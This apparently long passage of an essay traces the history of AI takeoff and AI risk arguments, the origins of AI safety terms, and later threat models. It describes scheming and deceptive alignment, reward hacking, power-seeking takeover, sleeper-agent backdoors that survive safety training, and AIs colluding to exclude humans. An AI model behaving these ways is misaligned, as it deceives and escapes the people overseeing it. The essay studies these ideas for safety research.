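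"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" discusses the historical record of human evolution, computer chips and chess programs. In 2008, Vassar had observed that people seem to gain chess rating points in proportion to their study time, while programs need many times more computing power for each similar gain. He found this bizarre, but Yudkowsky thought it natural because Deep Blue searched through possible moves, while Kasparov searched through patterns he had noticed in the game. If so, the returns on extra hardware depend on how good the software is, and data from one kind of system may be a poor guide to another. The paper didn't estimate a value for k that would have settled the dispute, and Yudkowsky presented much of it as a list of open problems.

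### Christiano's slower takeoff

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, made a new argument against fast takeoff in *Takeoff speeds*. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown, so even a "slow" takeoff would be very rapid. He argued mainly that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at a task, someone will usually have built one that is slightly worse. Companies will put that one to use, so the world will already be changing quickly when the better one arrives.

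He also answered the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution was selecting for survival and reproduction, and the ability to develop technology was mostly a side effect. When a change in the brain suddenly made technology possible, it produced large gains that evolution had not been selecting for. AI companies search for useful abilities all the time, so they are less likely to miss such gains. This is a better objection than pointing to diminishing returns, because it accepts that human ability did jump and explains why AI might not.

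MIRI published a long discussion between Christiano and Yudkowsky in November 2021. Christiano expected world output to accelerate gradually, and Yudkowsky doubted it would. He thought regulation and slow-moving institutions could keep AI out of areas such as housing and medicine until it was powerful enough not to need permission, so economic statistics might look unremarkable until shortly before takeoff. Christiano thought people would find profitable uses for AI much earlier. They had trouble finding forecasts on which they clearly differed, because Yudkowsky's view allowed several years of fairly ordinary progress before a takeoff.

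One forecast they did find was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano gave an AI less than an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores. If the forecasts are taken as 8% and 16%, this result is one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, because he gave it twice the probability. If no AI had won, that would have been only about 0.13 bits in Christiano's favour. The result suggests that Christiano underestimated AI progress in mathematics, but neither company's success depended on an AI that had redesigned itself.

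### How the 2008 scenario compares with AI today

On 3 December 2008 Yudkowsky listed some futures that his theory allowed and some that it did not. In one allowed future that he thought less likely, programmers with only partial understanding push an AI smoothly up to average human ability. The AI can't redesign itself, and it already uses so much hardware that adding more doesn't set off a takeoff. He said this would count against him to some degree, and it describes fairly well how companies have developed large language models. Their engineers understand the training process much better than what the finished model has learned, and training takes months in enormous data centres. A model could not train a better successor on a few thousand hijacked home computers.

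Yudkowsky's theory did not allow such an AI to surpass a very smart human and keep improving smoothly without ever gaining insight into its own workings or setting off an intelligence explosion. He also ruled out the future he attributed to Hanson, in which many specialized AIs trade skills and only the whole collection can do everything a person can. He compared it to a world economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs. His prediction on this point has held up better than Hanson's, since each of the leading systems uses a single model to write code, translate and discuss medicine.

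The rest of the record is mixed. Hanson expected brain emulations to come first, and they have not. He also took Cyc seriously, but the systems that succeeded learned from huge amounts of text rather than from facts entered by hand. He was right that content and computing power would matter a great deal. In 2011 he observed that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously, and much of the progress since then fits that description. Several companies now compete at the frontier, and ideas and employees move between them, as he predicted. Yudkowsky could point to the transformer, the 2017 design behind most language models, as a powerful discovery about architecture, but Google published it and its competitors soon used it too.

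AI systems already do some of the work of building their successors, but this self-improvement loop appears to be weak so far. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress in 2026, and Cunningham and colleagues concluded that September that the feedback loops were not yet self-sustaining. Both findings are evidence against the idea that a takeoff begins as soon as AI contributes to AI research. They are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's own version, in which human programmers do most of the work of improving an AI for years before it reaches the critical point. Fermi's pile also looked unimpressive at 56 layers, but Fermi could calculate where the threshold was, and nobody can yet do that for AI research.

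Most people who now take a fast takeoff seriously describe something slower and more expensive than the 2008 version. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI speeding up research over many months inside a company with vast computing resources and close rivals. Such accounts have largely dropped the cheap, unnoticed AI that takes over the world in a weekend, but they keep the idea that progress could accelerate sharply once AI can do the work of AI researchers, and that a modest lead could then become a very large one.

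The basic loop in these accounts comes from Good, and economists worked out much of the mathematics of growth that feeds on itself. The essays added reasons to expect a threshold, such as unused computing power and the moment when an AI can do AI theory for itself. Hanson's objections have also lasted. When people today argue about whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop an intelligence explosion, they are continuing his side of the debate, whether or not they have read it.

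## Which words of AI safety come from the essays

Words are easier to trace than arguments because they leave dated records. Of the fifteen well-known terms below, only three seem to have started in the essays, although most of the others came from Yudkowsky's earlier writing or from people he knew. Yudkowsky popularized "foom", a word people now use when they argue about AI, in his 2008 debate with Hanson. Most researchers who study how to make powerful AI do what people want now call their subject "alignment", but neither man used that name for it in the debate.

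### Fifteen terms and their earliest known uses

Somebody may still find an earlier use of any term in the table, as has already happened with "value alignment". Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter published a paper on value alignment between users and software agents in 2002. People often credit the term to Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, who wrote about "the value alignment problem" in November 2014. Hardly anyone cited the 2002 paper, and Russell may not have known about it.

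Some AI safety terms came into use through more than one person. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or switch it off, even when its goals would give it a reason to resist. MIRI's 2014 paper "Corrigibility" took its title from a word that Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had suggested to the researchers. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2021 about "schemers", AIs that behave well in training so that they can pursue other goals later. "Scheming" became a standard term after Carlsmith published a long report on it in 2023.

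In the table, "by" marks a term that may well be older than the date given.

| Term | Earliest known use | Where it came from | Connection with the essays | Use today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI | by 2001 | Yudkowsky | Their usual name for the whole problem | Mostly historical |
| Hard takeoff | by 2001 | Yudkowsky and the mailing lists he wrote for | Title and subject of a December 2008 essay | "Fast takeoff" is more common |
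| Value alignment | 2002; 2014 for advanced AI | Shapiro and Shachter; Russell | None as a term | Very common, shortened to "alignment" |
| Paperclip maximizer | 2003 for the example, by 2004 for the name | Yudkowsky or Bostrom | A stock example | Common |
| Complexity of value | 2007 for the claim, by 2010 for the fixed name | Yudkowsky and LessWrong readers | A central argument | Mainly on LessWrong |
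| Optimization power | by 2008 | Yudkowsky | Defined there in bits | Specialist; "optimization pressure" is more common |
| Foom | by 2008 | Yudkowsky | Popularized in the debate with Hanson | Informal |
| p(doom) | May 2009 | Tim Tyler | A reader's comment on a Yudkowsky post | Common, especially in the press |
| Orthogonality thesis | 2012 | Bostrom | Earlier arguments for much of the claim | Common |
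| Instrumental convergence | 2012 | Bostrom, building on Omohundro | A similar phrase in a 2008 comment by Yudkowsky | Common |
| Treacherous turn | 2014 | Bostrom | The idea, in a reader's comment | Partly replaced by "scheming" |
| Corrigibility | 2014 | Miles and MIRI | None as a term | Common |
| Reward hacking | by 2016 | Machine learning | Similar examples, such as the smile machine | Very common |
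| Inner alignment | 2019 | Hubinger and colleagues | An indirect link, through the comparison with evolution | Common |
| Scheming | by 2021 | Cotra, then Carlsmith | The idea, in a reader's comment | Very common |

### Where the words began

The three terms that began in the essays are "foom", "optimization power" and "complexity of value", though the last two began there only partly. Yudkowsky had been writing about powerful optimization processes since at least 2004, and in 2008 he added the measurement in bits. He argued in the essays that human values are complex, but "complexity of value" became a fixed label through LessWrong, where Wei Dai used it in the title of a post in January 2010.

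None of the three is now among the field's main terms. "Optimization pressure" is much more common, but people can use it without knowing Yudkowsky's formula. In 2025, OpenAI researchers warned against putting strong optimization pressure on the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because the model may learn to hide what it is doing. They meant that developers shouldn't train hard against that text, a point that doesn't involve measuring optimization in bits. Biologists had also long talked about "selection pressure", so people could easily arrive at "optimization pressure" independently.

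"Friendly AI", "hard takeoff" and the paperclip example were in circulation before Overcoming Bias opened, so the essays can only have passed them on. The newer name "squiggle maximizer" has not caught on much. LessWrong's page on the example, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, lists five posts published after the name changed in spring 2023 that have "paperclip" in their titles, and none that have "squiggle".

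Bostrom supplied three of the terms used most often in academic discussions of the risk. He named the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence in a philosophy journal in 2012. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* added the "treacherous turn", in which an AI that cooperated while it was weak stops cooperating once it is strong enough. Researchers could now cite a journal article or an Oxford University Press book instead of a series of blog posts.

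The newest terms come from several places. "Corrigibility" came from MIRI, which also supported the paper that introduced "inner alignment". Machine-learning researchers, who needed a name for something their own systems did, made "reward hacking" a standard term. AI companies have adopted terms from all these groups. For example, Anthropic discusses how corrigible Claude should be in the document describing the character it wants Claude to have.

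About half of the fifteen terms therefore come from Yudkowsky or from work that MIRI did or supported, and three more come from Bostrom. This suggests that a small community had a large influence on the vocabulary, but the proportion depends on which terms are listed. Yudkowsky's share would be smaller if the list included "jailbreak", "red-teaming", "interpretability" and "reinforcement learning from human feedback", which AI safety researchers often use.

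### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

In 2001 Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI as the study of how to produce "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. This definition covered what a machine does, regardless of whether it had kind feelings or its designers had simply limited what it could do. But readers who hadn't seen the definition could easily take "friendly" to describe a machine's personality. The name was also closely tied to Yudkowsky and his proposals for what such an AI should aim at.

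By 2014 more academics were taking the subject seriously, and both MIRI and Russell wanted a new name for it. Neither liked Bostrom's term, "the control problem". People at MIRI thought it sounded as though the machine would already be heading the wrong way and somebody would have to wrestle with it. A draft of MIRI's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014, but by 20 November MIRI had changed it to "aligned AI". Russell's essay on the value alignment problem appeared the same month.

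It is still unclear who coined the term. People at MIRI remember Russell suggesting it in conversation, but when asked at a public event, he said he hadn't coined it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, say that the "Corrigibility" paper introduced the phrase "AI alignment problem". Most likely, Russell used the longer phrase and MIRI shortened it by dropping the word "value". MIRI's researchers didn't want people to think that teaching a machine human values was the whole problem.

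The shorter name then spread from MIRI to people who disagreed with MIRI about a great deal. Christiano, whose blog was called "AI Control", was using "alignment" by 2016 and had renamed the blog by 2018. That year Rohin Shah started a newsletter on alignment research, and the Alignment Forum opened. Wikipedia's editors adopted the term in April 2020, and six months later Brian Christian published a popular book called *The Alignment Problem*. Russell, however, went back to "control" in the subtitle of his 2019 book. Most people who now talk about AI alignment therefore probably owe the word partly to MIRI, though Yudkowsky used a different name in the essays.

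The meaning of "aligned" changed as the word spread. In its 2014 agenda, MIRI called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". In a second agenda, from July 2016, MIRI used the word as shorthand for "aligned with the interests of the operators". In 2018 Christiano proposed a narrower meaning, calling an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. An AI that loyally helps a dictator stay in power would fail the first definition but could meet the other two.

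This drift probably made the term easier for companies to adopt. A company can test whether a model follows instructions and refuses certain requests, but not whether a superintelligence would give humanity a good future. MIRI also aimed lower, but because its researchers had come to think that AI was advancing too quickly for anyone to work out an ideal goal in time. They concentrated on getting a powerful system to do a few specific things safely, which "Friendly AI" would not have described well.

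### How well AI researchers know the terms

The best evidence of how far this vocabulary has spread among AI researchers is a small survey. Severin Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and received 111 responses, about 10%. Most of those contacted had written machine-learning papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He also contacted about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the work.

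Respondents rated how well they knew several terms on a five-level scale: "never heard of it," "heard of it," "know a little," "know a fair amount," and "know it well."

| Term | Know it well or a fair amount | Never heard of it or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

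"Scalable oversight" means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than the people checking them. "Coherent extrapolated volition" is the title of Yudkowsky's 2004 paper and his name for what humanity would want on reflection. It is the only one of the four terms that is clearly his. It was also the least familiar, as expected, because Field had chosen it as an example of highly specialized knowledge.

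Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the name. The mistake makes the term sound much more obscure than it was.

Many respondents were also unfamiliar with specialist terms from machine learning. About 43% had never heard of "empirical risk minimization" or had only heard of it, although it is the textbook name for choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Low familiarity with "instrumental convergence" is therefore partly to be expected, as with any technical term outside someone's specialty.

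The people who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. For example, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. That may be partly true, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject. The link was also often weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

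In a small experiment, Field also gave each respondent one of four short readings, including an excerpt from Russell's November 2014 essay, and then asked for their opinions again. Their views hardly changed. The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, because a few minutes of reading can't replace knowledge of a literature and only 87 people reached the last third of the survey. But it doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if someone explained the terms to them.

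People interested in AI safety may also have been more likely to reply, in which case the terms are even less familiar to AI researchers generally. The comparisons between professions are especially unreliable. Every average that Field reports for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that the group contained only seven people.

### Measuring what people write

Another group of researchers studied how writing about AI risk on LessWrong changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They collected posts tagged "ai-risk" or "alignment" from the year before the release and the year after. They read a small sample closely and identified two ways of writing about risk. Posts about "abstract" risk discuss what a future superintelligence might do, using ideas like instrumental convergence and the paperclip maximizer. Posts about "tangible" risk discuss harm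 from existing systems, especially when people misuse them to write malware or build weapons.

The researchers then wrote 32 typical sentences for each category. One of the abstract sentences was about nanobots taking apart everything on Earth to make paperclips, and one of the tangible ones was about users getting round ChatGPT's safety rules. A program measured how close each post was in meaning to each sentence, and gave the post two scores:

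score for a category = 0.7 × similarity to the closest sentence + 0.3 × average similarity to all 32

The program put each post in the category with the higher score. Three people also sorted a test set of 40 posts, and the program matched their agreed answer 85% of the time. Before they discussed the posts, any two of the people had agreed about 80% of the time, so the program did fairly well at a task with no sharp boundaries.

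The study classified 884 posts and found that the share about tangible risk rose from 28.5% in the year before ChatGPT's release to 39.5% in the year after. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, there was a smaller and less certain shift in the same direction. The change doesn't seem to have come from a split between two groups of authors. Across all posts, 94% of authors had written in both categories, though the figure fell to 2.3% when only the clearest examples were counted.

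The study didn't compare LessWrong with another forum, so it can't show that ChatGPT caused the change, although that is an obvious explanation. The program also classified posts by topic rather than by the author's position, so a post attacking the paperclip argument would probably count as abstract, just like one defending it. The older way of talking about risk had become less common on the site Yudkowsky founded, but about 60% of the posts after ChatGPT's release were still closer to the abstract sentences. The data end in November 2023.

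In 2022 Jan Kirchner and colleagues collected a large set of alignment papers and posts and used software to sort them by topic. They found a fast-growing field with several subfields developing in parallel. Sorting documents by topic doesn't show where terms came from. A collection like this could help, but someone would have to find the first dated uses of each term, follow the citations from there, and check whether early users had been reading the essays. Nobody appears to have done this systematically for the terms in the table.

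### Why a shared word is weak evidence

Using an unusual word is good evidence of contact with its source. Two people are unlikely to invent "foom" separately, so anyone who uses it has probably come across the 2008 debate or someone influenced by it. "Scheming" and "alignment" are ordinary English words, so using them is much weaker evidence. Even when someone clearly picked up a word from Yudkowsky's circle, that doesn't show that they also accepted an argument.

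The term "p(doom)" is now used very differently from how it was at first. The earliest known example is in a comment that Tim Tyler, a frequent critic of the essays, wrote under one of Yudkowsky's LessWrong posts in May 2009. Tyler asked why people had so consistently overestimated the chance of doom, and suggested that some wanted attention and others wanted to see themselves as saving the world. He was writing about the end of the world in general, and one of his examples was the astronomer Martin Rees, who had put civilization's chance of surviving the century at about one half.

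The term now refers to a catastrophe caused by AI, and many of the people who use it are the kind Tyler was criticizing. They also mean different things by it. In *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), Isaac King pointed out that it can stand for the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, within a century or two, or shortly after somebody builds a superintelligence. Suppose you think there is a 40% chance of superintelligence this century and a 50% chance that it would kill everyone. Your p(doom) is 50% if superintelligence arrives, 20% for the century, and possibly below 1% for the next ten years. Two people who both answer "20%" may therefore have very different views of the risk.

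An idea can also survive without its original wording, so searching the essays for "scheming" would miss an early description of it. In 2008 a reader of *Magical Categories* described an AI that pleases its programmers while it is weak so that it can pursue a different goal later. Bostrom called this a treacherous turn, Hubinger and colleagues called a version of it deceptive alignment, and Cotra and Carlsmith wrote about schemers.

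The idea has changed a little with each new name. Bostrom wrote mainly about the moment when an AI becomes strong enough to act against people. Hubinger and colleagues examined how training might produce a deceptive AI. Researchers who test today's language models often use "scheming" more broadly, for a model that secretly works against its developers or users, sometimes to pursue a goal the testers gave it.

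Field's survey also shows that people can believe something like a theory without knowing its name. Of his respondents, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs. That is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, though someone could believe it for other reasons. Only 37% knew even a little about the term "instrumental convergence". If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% of them expected the behaviour while knowing no more than the theory's name, and some had never heard of it. They could have got the idea from a film, a colleague or their own reasoning, and we can't tell which from the terms they know.

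## Which present threat models carry the essays' arguments

Someone can hold one of Yudkowsky's views without knowing his name for it, so comparing arguments is a better test of his influence than comparing words. The essays describe a path from building an AI to losing almost everything people value. It rests on five claims:

- Independence: a machine can be extremely capable and still have almost any goal.
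- Fragility: if its goals are slightly wrong and it pursues them without limit, the future will be worth almost nothing.
- Fast, local takeoff: one project's AI can go from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability before anyone else catches up.
- One chance: people won't be able to correct the first serious mistake and try again.
- Single control: one system will end up with enough power to decide what happens to everyone.

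Some of these support others. If a takeoff is fast and local, one system will probably gain control, and people will then have no second chance. But even all five together don't explain why the methods developers actually use would produce a machine with bad goals. Independence shows only that such a machine is possible. Later writers have spent much of their effort trying to explain why those methods would produce one.

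We learn more by supposing that a claim is false and seeing whether the author's case for worrying about AI still holds than by checking citations. Citations help show where the author found the claim, but people also cite famous books out of politeness.

### From the blog to the academic press

In *The Intelligence Explosion* (2011), Anna Salamon of SIAI and Nick Bostrom outlined an academic version of the case. They thought that people might build broadly human-level AI this century, and that systems far more capable than all of humanity might follow fairly soon afterwards. They planned to set out the assumptions behind this view and the evidence for them.

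The full chapter came out in 2012 in a book from the academic publisher Springer, with Muehlhauser replacing Bostrom as Salamon's co-author. Muehlhauser had posted parts of a draft on LessWrong and worked in much of the feedback from its readers. He and Salamon argued that an intelligence explosion had a good chance of following human-level AI, and that an uncontrolled one could destroy everything we value. They defined intelligence as a capacity for "efficient cross-domain optimization", a phrase from the title of an essay Yudkowsky had published in October 2008.

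In a companion chapter, Muehlhauser and Helm examined well-known moral theories and argued that a powerful machine following any of them exactly would do something terrible. A machine that maximized pleasure, for example, might replace people's lives with direct stimulation of their brains. This argument extends the case against single-principle goals from *Fake Utility Functions*. They cited nine works on the general danger of a machine whose goals differ from ours, none of them a blog post. The nine include a 2000 article by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a 2004 book by the judge Richard Posner, Bostrom's 2003 paper and Yudkowsky's 2008 book chapter.

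### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, brought the argument to a much larger audience. His chapter on the speed of an intelligence explosion uses a simple formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

"Optimization power" here means the amount of skilled design work that goes into improving the system, not Yudkowsky's measure in bits. "Recalcitrance" is how hard the system is to improve. At first people do most of the design work. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point after which the system does most of it.

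The formula connects to the growth model in which intelligence, I, increases at a rate of I^k. If the system does all its own design work, optimization power equals I. If recalcitrance then stays at 1, k is 1 and growth is exponential. If each gain makes the next one easier, with recalcitrance at 1/I, k is 2 and intelligence becomes infinite at time 1. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of I, k is 0.5 and growth is gradual. Bostrom therefore restates the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson as a question about how recalcitrance changes. He thought a takeoff lasting between minutes and a few years was more likely than one lasting decades.

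Next he asks whether one project would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. The answer depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between competitors. If the leader is six months ahead and its takeoff lasts a week, it finishes long before its nearest rival begins. If takeoff lasts ten years, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

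Bostrom then combines three claims. The first superintelligence may have a decisive advantage, its goals may be almost anything, and most goals would give it a reason to gather resources and remove threats. People own resources and could be a threat, so the default outcome could easily be catastrophe. He illustrates fragility with a machine whose goal is to make people smile, so it paralyses their faces into permanent grins. Yudkowsky had given almost the same example in *Magical Categories*.

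Bostrom credits Yudkowsky with some of this material. Following Yudkowsky, he argues that the difference in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny on a scale that includes other possible minds. He also spends much of a chapter on coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for what an AI should aim at. "Seed AI", the book's term for a simple AI that improves itself, also comes from Yudkowsky.

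Bostrom's book adds much to the essays. He compares several routes to superintelligence, including brain emulation and genetic enhancement, and seven ways of giving a machine values. He sorts methods of control into those that limit what an AI can do and those that shape what it wants. He also considers "multipolar" outcomes, in which many powerful systems share the world and none dominates. Those chapters would still be useful if takeoff were slow, but the central argument would have to change, because it depends on the first superintelligence getting far ahead. The publisher's summary keeps the emphasis on a single opportunity. Humanity's advantage, it says, is that "we get to make the first move", and the question is how to achieve a "controlled detonation". Bostrom passed on all five claims, though he treated fast takeoff and single control as likely, not certain.

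### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Two years later, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley deliberately broke with this way of arguing in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended harm from badly designed machine-learning systems. They said that discussing accidents didn't require extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which could lead to imprecise speculation.

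"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems that can occur even if the robot isn't intelligent. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it (a negative side effect), or switch off its own camera so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). It might throw away someone's phone because asking about every object would take too long (scalable oversight), or put a wet mop in an electrical socket to see what happens (unsafe exploration). A cleaning method that works in an office might also be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

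The vase example resembles Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump. Amodei and colleagues point out that you can penalize the robot for breaking the vase, but you may not be able to list everything else it could damage. An objective that mentions only one part of the environment implicitly gives the rest no value. Yudkowsky used the same reasoning to conclude that no safe wish is smaller than a whole human morality.

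"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests that, since breaking furniture is bad whatever the robot's task is, a designer might penalize impact in general. A simple version penalizes any difference between the room's present and original states, but such a robot would also try to stop anyone else from changing anything. A better version compares the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. Even this can go wrong, because a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box will drop it.

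They also considered penalizing "empowerment", which measures in bits how much an agent's choices could affect its future surroundings. A button that cuts off the power to a million homes counts for at most one bit, since the agent can only press it or not. As with the coin-obsessed AI in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, the number of bits is a poor guide to the damage.

The introduction to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter for the long-term implications of powerful AI. The paper lists FHI and MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community", and Amodei and colleagues describe MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own. They also cite a 2012 LessWrong post by Armstrong that asked for help with the mathematics of reducing an AI's impact, and a paper by Hibbard, whose smile machine Yudkowsky had criticized. They knew work from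 Yudkowsky's circle and used some of it, but most of their 170 references are to other research.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) doesn't depend on the essays' claims that intelligence and goals are independent, that an AI could rapidly improve itself, that humanity gets only one chance, or that a single system would take control. It uses only a mild form of the claim that value is fragile, which is that a random change to a good situation will usually make it worse. Its argument would stand even if the stronger form were false. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the paper's problems with harms from systems already in use, a test that couldn't be applied to the 2008 takeoff scenario, and looks for aspects of those harms that the paper's definitions miss.

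### Carlsmith's six premises

*Concrete Problems* avoided the question of whether AI could end human control altogether. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, returned to it without relying on most of the older assumptions. His argument covers the period up to 2070. Each premise has a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
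| People will be able to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands what power would let it do | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| It will be much harder to build such AI so that it doesn't seek power in unintended ways than to build AI that does but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
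| This will grow until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to above 10%.

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" keeps a version of the essays' claim that intelligence and goals are independent. An AI trained to collect bananas in a world full of people may come to understand exactly what they mean by good behaviour, and behave well when they reward it with bananas, while still caring only about bananas. The essays' claim that human value is fragile matters mainly in the report's last premise, that humanity's loss of control to AI would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith gives a 95% probability. Someone who thinks a future run by machines has an even chance of being good could lower that to 50%, which would reduce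 the overall risk estimate from about 5% to 2.7%. They would still expect a substantial chance that people lose control.

Carlsmith differs most from the essays on takeoff. He separates five ideas that people often combine: progress could be very rapid, break from past trends, leave one group far ahead, speed up further progress, or come from a single AI rewriting itself. He thinks all five could matter, but his argument assumes none of them. A fast, local takeoff would mostly affect the premise that humanity permanently loses power. If it made that premise certain and changed nothing else, his total risk estimate would rise from 5% to about 13%.

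Carlsmith also replaces "one chance" with a weaker claim: people would have some room for trial and error, but much less than they had with aeroplanes, because a power-seeking AI could spread like an engineered virus. Early systems may lie to people or try to escape from a test, and these "warning shots" could help people fix the problem. But training that punishes an AI for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people can detect. People may also know about a danger and fail to stop it. He compares this to climate change, which scientists first calculated in 1896.

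People could also lose control of the world without any single AI taking over. Carlsmith observes that no one person or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in how it is run. Many AIs could leave people in the same position while competing with one another.

He cites Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, along with work by Bostrom, Russell, Christiano and others, as examples of the worry he examines. But he avoids relying on utility functions, and says that by "intelligence" he does not mean anything like "optimization power". His argument has since become a standard starting point. For example, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table that matches its claims to his premises.

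### Threat models based on machine learning

In November 2022 Zachary Kenton, Rohin Shah and colleagues on DeepMind's safety team published "Clarifying AI X-risk", a review of threat models. They asked what technical fault each writer expected and how it would lead to catastrophe. The faults were goal misspecification, which they called specification gaming, and goal misgeneralization. Either could lead to catastrophe through an AI that seeks power or through harmful interaction among many systems. Kenton and his colleagues found more agreement than researchers' public arguments suggested.

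The team's own shared threat model starts with a large neural network that developers train further with human feedback. A mixture of the two faults, with goal misgeneralization contributing slightly more, gives the network a goal its developers didn't intend. The network realizes it needs power to achieve that goal and hides its intentions until it is safe to act. This threat model uses independence and instrumental convergence, but it doesn't need a sudden takeoff or a single winner. The team drew on recent alignment research, including Carlsmith's report. They also reviewed work by Yudkowsky's colleague Soares, so Yudkowsky's circle was still part of the discussion.

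Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, did more to connect the argument with experiments. They criticized most earlier writings, including ones by Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Carlsmith, for relying on abstract concepts without grounding them in modern machine learning. They examined how much of the case they could rebuild for a model that learns from human approval.

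The first step is that training an AI on human approval rewards it for appearing to do well. Researchers once tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, but it learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people judging it. A more capable model might also learn to tell when people were checking its work and cheat only when they weren't. Ngo and colleagues asked a 2023 version of GPT-4 difficult questions about its own design and training, and it answered 85% correctly. This is evidence that models can have accurate information about themselves, but not that they use it to cheat.

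Next they ask which goals training will produce. They expect a model to be more likely to learn a goal if pursuing it consistently earns reward. "Convince people" may earn more than "tell the truth" if the people giving rewards have false beliefs. "Gather resources" may also earn reward because resources help with many tasks. The training algorithm determines which goals the model learns, so the model doesn't get to choose the decent one. Yudkowsky had made the same point in *Ghosts in the Machine*, but they give a specific account of what selects the goals.

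They also keep a milder form of fragility, taken directly from Yudkowsky. They cite his 2015 work on the "nearest unblocked strategy", the idea that an AI pursuing a bad goal will find any small gap in the rules meant to restrain it. An AI might want to make money but also have learned to be honest, with an idea of honesty that agrees with ours for 999 of every 1,000 plans. If it picked an acceptable plan at random, it would rarely deceive anyone. But if it searches for the most profitable plan and dishonesty is profitable, it will tend to pick the one that it considers honest and we would call dishonest. They support this with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes.

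The last step is deceptive alignment. Suppose an AI is trained for 100 steps and then used for 10,000, and it gains one point each time it does something its developers don't want. An AI that cares only about the current step misbehaves immediately, and training removes the tendency. A more dangerous AI that plans ahead can behave well for the 100 training steps, keep its goal and then collect 10,000 points. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built such behaviour into large models and found that it often survived safety training. This shows that the behaviour can persist, but not that it will develop by itself.

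Ngo and colleagues expect progress to speed up once AI automates AI research, and think this could quickly produce superhuman systems. Such a speedup would make the danger worse, but their argument about misaligned goals doesn't depend on it. They cite Bostrom for both instrumental convergence and recursive self-improvement. By 2022, researchers could cite his *Superintelligence* for self-improvement instead of Good or Yudkowsky.

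### Two versions of the older story

The older story still appeared in 2025 in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, working with Scott Alexander. In it, a leading American company's AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027 and a superintelligence by the end of that year. Near its peak pace, the company makes about a year's worth of normal research progress every week. Meanwhile, training has given one of the company's models goals that its developers didn't want.

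AI 2027 describes a fast and fairly local takeoff, in which one company stays ahead of a Chinese competitor. It has two endings. In one, the developers catch the model working against them, switch to systems they can understand better and keep control, so they get a chance to correct a mistake. In the other, they keep using the model, and people die after the American and Chinese AIs agree to share control instead of one AI taking it alone. Yudkowsky had told Hanson in 2008 that several AIs could easily settle their differences and leave people out.

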